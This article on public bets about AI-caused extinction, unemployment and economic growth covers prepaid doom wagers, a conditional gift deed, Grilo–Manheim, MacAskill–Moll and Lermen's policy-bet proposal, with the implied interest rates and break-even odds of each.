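After Grilo announced the bet, many more people offered to bet against Colbourn, but almost no one took his side. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one forum member offered him the same bet for $10,000, and a commenter called Marcus was willing to bet up to six figures. Another commenter, writing on behalf of several people, offered to bet any amount above $1,000, with their winnings going to animal charities. The smallest offer, from the "AI-concerned" commenter, started at $100.

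A commenter called Remmelt wrote "I'm happy to join that bet", apparently taking Colbourn's side, but then explained that this meant betting on survival. Another commenter, James, asked whether anyone would bet on doom if they had to repay only the original sum plus inflation, and nobody volunteered. Those terms would give the pessimist an interest-free loan, which would benefit even someone certain of survival, but for the same reason no optimist would offer it.

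Colbourn could probably have bargained, because many people wanted to pay upfront and nobody else was asking for the money. An optimist with Grilo's assumptions (5% a year from shares and a 90% chance of payment) would break even if repaid 1.33 times the stake after 3.67 years, a return of about 8% a year. For €10,000, that is €13,300 rather than €20,000. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had argued for a loan, thought a real market would have given Colbourn a much better price.

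But the volunteers were responding to the terms Colbourn had already accepted, and none said they would take less. His earlier offer on X was cheaper for him, at about 15% a year, and it attracted one person, for $30, though few people may have seen it. By June 2024 he was discussing sums similar to Grilo's with a couple of others, and the difficulty was guaranteeing that he would pay. He had plenty of optimists to bet with, but most were strangers who would be lending to him on trust.

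### A conditional gift instead of a wager

Colbourn made another deal in March 2025, which forum user bruce (2025) described in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*. Under the deal, bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a campaign group that Colbourn had chosen. In return, Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each sum only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time.

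This definition of doom is wider than Grilo's. A disaster that killed seven in every eight of the world's more than eight billion people could cancel Colbourn's debt to bruce, but any surviving heir would still owe Grilo €20,000. As in the 2024 terms, the cause doesn't have to be AI. NickLaing, a forum member, would have accepted a threshold of five billion, because he thought a catastrophe that reduced the population that far would probably reduce it to one billion.

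A deed is a formal signed document that, in English law and systems based on it, can make a promise binding even if the other side gives nothing in return. That suited this deal, because bruce paid a charity rather than Colbourn. Using a deed also avoided calling the arrangement a bet or a loan, either of which might have caused the legal problems Jason had described, though a court could still treat it as one. In bruce's view, doubts about enforcement were discouraging people from making such deals, and a public template might help. Tyrone-Jay Barugh supplied the template, which bruce chose as the easiest option available, without promising that it would be enforceable.

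The repayment multiple is 1.5, compared with 2 for Grilo, and bruce described the implied odds as less favourable than Grilo's. But bruce gets part of the money back after only 16 months. The yearly real interest rate r satisfies

5,000 = 3,125 / (1 + r)^1.34 + 4,375 / (1 + r)^2.84,

which gives about 21%, almost exactly Grilo's rate. If the risk of doom is the same every year, and Colbourn values early and late money equally, he breaks even on either deal when that risk is about 17% a year.

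The world's population was well above a billion in July 2026, so the first sum fell due. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether Colbourn paid it. This was the first large repayment due in any of his doom bets, so knowing whether he paid would be the best evidence yet of how reliably he pays his debts.

NickLaing offered to make the same deal at half the size. He saw it as something like a "donation trade" more than a wager. He liked the idea of making doom very slightly less likely while earning more than the market for a charity of his choice. Someone who values PauseAI's work gets something from the deal even if Colbourn never repays, so their willingness to bet is weaker evidence of how safe they think the world is.

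By then Colbourn wanted deals of $10,000 to $250,000 lasting about five years, preferably with donors who would not otherwise support PauseAI. bruce also suggested fixing the repayment in shares of an American stock index instead of cash. Under those terms, Grilo would not have missed the rise in share prices since 2024, but Colbourn would have had to pay for it.

### Caplan's second bet

Bryan Caplan announced a bet with Colbourn in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026 (Caplan, 2026). Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The other terms are the ones Yudkowsky accepted in 2017. Caplan wrote that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since then. Perhaps Colbourn's earlier approaches never reached him.

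The deadline is the same as in 2017 but much closer, so Caplan doubles his money in 3.7 years instead of 13, a real return of about 21% a year. Caplan thought pessimists should be just as pleased with the new terms, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people had expected.

Colbourn thought a good signal required a larger stake, but Caplan, who responded "Bah!" to the idea of AI-driven extinction, was the dismissive opponent he had hoped for.

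A reader agreed with Caplan's taunt that sincere doomers would borrow heavily, and couldn't see why they weren't betting far more. Both assumed that a pessimist would want to spend the money on pleasure, but Colbourn had directed the money from Grilo and bruce to campaigners. In another discussion, a forum user pointed out a practical difficulty. Borrowers who spend a loan can't use that money to repay it, so without other savings they can borrow only against future earnings, and lenders won't lend much against those.

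The table compares the prepaid bets with Colbourn's offer on X.

| Bet | Sum paid first | Repayment multiple | Length | Definition of doom | Real yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | 2 | 13 years | Nonaligned AI has ended the world, with no biological humans left on the Earth's surface | 5.5% |
| Colbourn's offer on X, 2023 | Up to $250,000 (one taker, about $30) | 2 | 5 years | AI doom | 15%, if adjusted for inflation |
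| Grilo–Colbourn, June 2024 | €10,000 | 2 | 3.67 years | Neither Colbourn nor any heir is alive | 21% |
| bruce–Colbourn, March 2025 | $5,000 | 1.5 | 1.3 years for the first part, 2.8 for the second | A billion humans or fewer | 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | 2 | 3.7 years | As in 2017 | 21% |

Colbourn's three completed deals have almost the same yearly rate, but they may not be independent estimates of a fair price, since Caplan reused his old terms and bruce had Grilo's bet to compare with. In June 2024 Colbourn gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years, which is a risk of about 13% a year if spread evenly. For him to break even on expected payout, all three bets require a risk of about 17% a year. Unless he had become more pessimistic by 2025, he needed some other benefit to justify the later deals too.

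### Grilo's offers on timelines and jobs

A proxy bet avoids some of these problems because the two sides bet on an event that should come before or alongside doom, such as high unemployment, and settle while people are still alive. Grilo has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, or against "what they supposedly imply".

Grilo proposed a specific bet in January 2025 in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (Grilo, 2025). It depended on a question about superintelligent AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site. To qualify, an AI had to match or beat the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sport and Nobel-level science. If Metaculus declared by the end of 2028 that such an AI existed, Grilo would pay $10,000 in January 2025 dollars. If not, the other person would pay him the same amount in January 2029.

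A commenter on LessWrong, a forum closely linked to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that this made one side of the bet depend on Metaculus, which might close before 2029, or remove or reword the question. Metaculus might also recognise a superintelligence years late, in which case Grilo would win despite being wrong about when it arrived. Grilo replied that new criteria would not obviously favour either side, and that he was open to cancelling the bet if the criteria changed. Cancelling would deal with rewording, but closure and delay favour Grilo, because he wins by default if nothing happens on the site.

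On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Pivocajs raised a more basic problem. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to be disastrous, so they would see the choice as being dead with $10,000 or alive and owing $10,000. Grilo suggested a later deadline to compensate. If the pessimist wins with probability w, collects after winning with probability q, and always pays after losing, the bet is profitable for them on average when w × q is greater than 1 − w. They need a 56% chance of winning if their chance of collecting is 80%, and a 91% chance if it is 10%. Grilo acknowledged that no deadline would work for someone who was pessimistic enough.

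Pivocajs wanted Grilo to pay first and thought repaying double would be too much, but would "start thinking about" repaying 1.5 times the sum in January 2029. That is less than 11% a year, about half the rate Colbourn agreed to pay. This is rare evidence of the terms another pessimist might accept, and it suggests that Colbourn's were unusually generous.

Grilo had also messaged some prominent people who worry about AI, but none took the bet. He thought the most likely reason was that they "do not actually believe in short AI timelines". That doesn't follow, given Pivocajs's objection. A person can be sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 and still refuse to bet on it at even odds, because they don't expect to be alive to collect.

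Grilo did find an opponent for a bet on unemployment, David Manheim. Manheim is a "superforecaster", a title that the company Good Judgment gives to its most accurate forecasters. Grilo (2025) reported in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* that the two agreed their terms on 19 May 2025. If the average monthly unemployment rate in the United States in 2027 is above 8%, Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation Manheim chooses. Otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to one that Grilo chooses. Either payment would be due in January 2028, the same month as Colbourn's debt to Grilo.

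Manheim breaks even if the chance of such high unemployment is one in three. The unemployment rate averaged 4% in 2024. Grilo's median forecast for 2027 was about the same, while Manheim's was above 6%. Grilo first suggested stakes of $10,000 against $5,000, and Manheim reduced them.

High unemployment is an imperfect sign of dangerous AI. Manheim expected AI to replace some workers, but he was also pessimistic about American economic policy and thought a recession increasingly likely, so he could win because of an ordinary recession. He could also lose even if AI became very dangerous, because companies might keep hiring while the technology improved. Thomas Kwa, a commenter who would have taken Grilo's side, expected AI companies to be able to afford to keep hiring.

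Manheim considered the odds close to fair and mainly wanted his unusually gloomy forecast on record. Another commenter, Dan Keys, objected that bets are most informative when both sides expect a large profit, and that someone who accepts break-even odds just to make a bet happen gives up much of that information. Kwa pointed out that Grilo was also offering two to one on the same threshold for 2029. Manheim's bet had an earlier date, which gave AI less time to affect jobs, so Kwa thought he should have got at least three to one. Manheim replied that he would of course have been happy to get better odds.

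Manheim wrote in September 2025 that if the government stopped collecting data for the official statistic for political reasons, he expected the two to appoint an arbiter or call off the bet. Such worries proved reasonable the following month, when a funding lapse left a gap in the price index.

### Finding something to bet on

People who disagree about doom find it hard to name an event they also disagree about. One forum user asked Grilo for $50,000 upfront and offered to repay $75,000 if AI could not do the work of a typical senior research engineer by 2031. Grilo said the sum was too large for him. He also agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by then and doubted only that explosive economic growth would follow, so a bet on automation would not have covered most of their disagreement.

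The Manheim bet began in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025). In that earlier bet, Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as revenue below set amounts at two or more of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. But Remmelt expected investment to collapse while subscription income mostly held up, so Remmelt could be right about the crash and still lose. The two had looked for a measure of investment but failed to agree on one.

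Economic growth is closer to what Grilo and many worried people disagree about. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a larger bet, agreed on X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. At these four-to-one odds, the side betting on rapid growth breaks even if its probability is 20%.

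The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. They also exclude AI systems from the population even if official statistics one day include them. As in Grilo's bet with Colbourn, no third party holds the money, and both sides rely on reputation.

Someone who expected explosive growth to kill everyone would have little reason to join MacAskill's side, because they could collect only if people survived. MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, which might need the money more if growth were that rapid. The bet is a good test of beliefs about growth, but a person can expect explosive growth without expecting it to kill everyone.

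Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet that covers both good and bad outcomes and runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan, who expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, judges whether it is plausible that Karnofsky has won.

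### Betting on protective policies

In 2026 Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argued on LessWrong that prepaid doom bets give neither side a coherent incentive. If doom comes, the pessimist has only a brief and mostly useless period to spend the money. The optimist has no reason to expect the pessimist to save any of it. If the pessimist sets aside enough to repay double, the bet just ties up their savings, the objection commenters had attributed to Yudkowsky in 2024.

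This is a good argument against betting on doom to pay for holidays. It is weaker against Colbourn, who wanted the money for campaigning.

Lermen proposed that pessimists bet on protective policies being adopted, such as a US federal moratorium on data centres or a US–China agreement on advanced AI. Pessimists think they will live longer if such a policy is adopted, so they would win money when they expect to have more time to use it and lose money when they expect to have less. Their opponent only has to think the policy will fail, and need not be optimistic about AI.

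Suppose a pessimist gives a moratorium a 10% chance of passing, and expects a 90% chance of living to use their money if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is worth 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 cents, to them. A dollar they keep is worth 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 54 cents. They should therefore pay up to 9/54, or about 17 cents, for a contract that someone unconcerned about doom would value at 10 cents.

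That willingness to pay more would make it easier to find an opponent. But commenters pointed out that the price would no longer be a clean forecast of whether the policy will pass. A trader who saw a price of 17 cents couldn't tell whether buyers thought the moratorium was likely or just wanted to have money if it passed.

Another commenter questioned whether pessimists should want the money in that world at all. If they plan to spend it on reducing the danger, it will do little good after an excellent policy has passed or if no useful policy has a chance. It does the most good when a decent policy passes or narrowly fails. Lermen replied that he had been thinking of money for personal use. For Colbourn, then, a policy bet would be a poor replacement for the prepaid one, which gave PauseAI the money at the start. A policy bet also ties up the pessimist's money until the result is known and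 gives the other bettor a financial reason to oppose the policy.

One commenter tried to fix the prepaid bet by giving the pessimist a year after the deadline to pay. The pessimist could spend everything, expecting doom, and earn the money back in the extra year if the world survived. This removes the need to lock up savings but makes payment depend on the pessimist's future earnings. The commenter admitted that people might find it hard to earn money by then.

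Some replies rejected the demand for bets. One repeated a comparison from X with people who feared nuclear war, asking whether they were hypocrites if they had not made extreme financial decisions. Another commenter was willing to bet on smaller disasters, such as an independent rogue AI by 2030, cults governed by AI by 2035, and more than 0.001 deaths from AI per 100,000 people by 2050. With eight billion people, that last threshold is about 80 deaths, so even someone who thought extinction practically impossible might expect AI to cause more.
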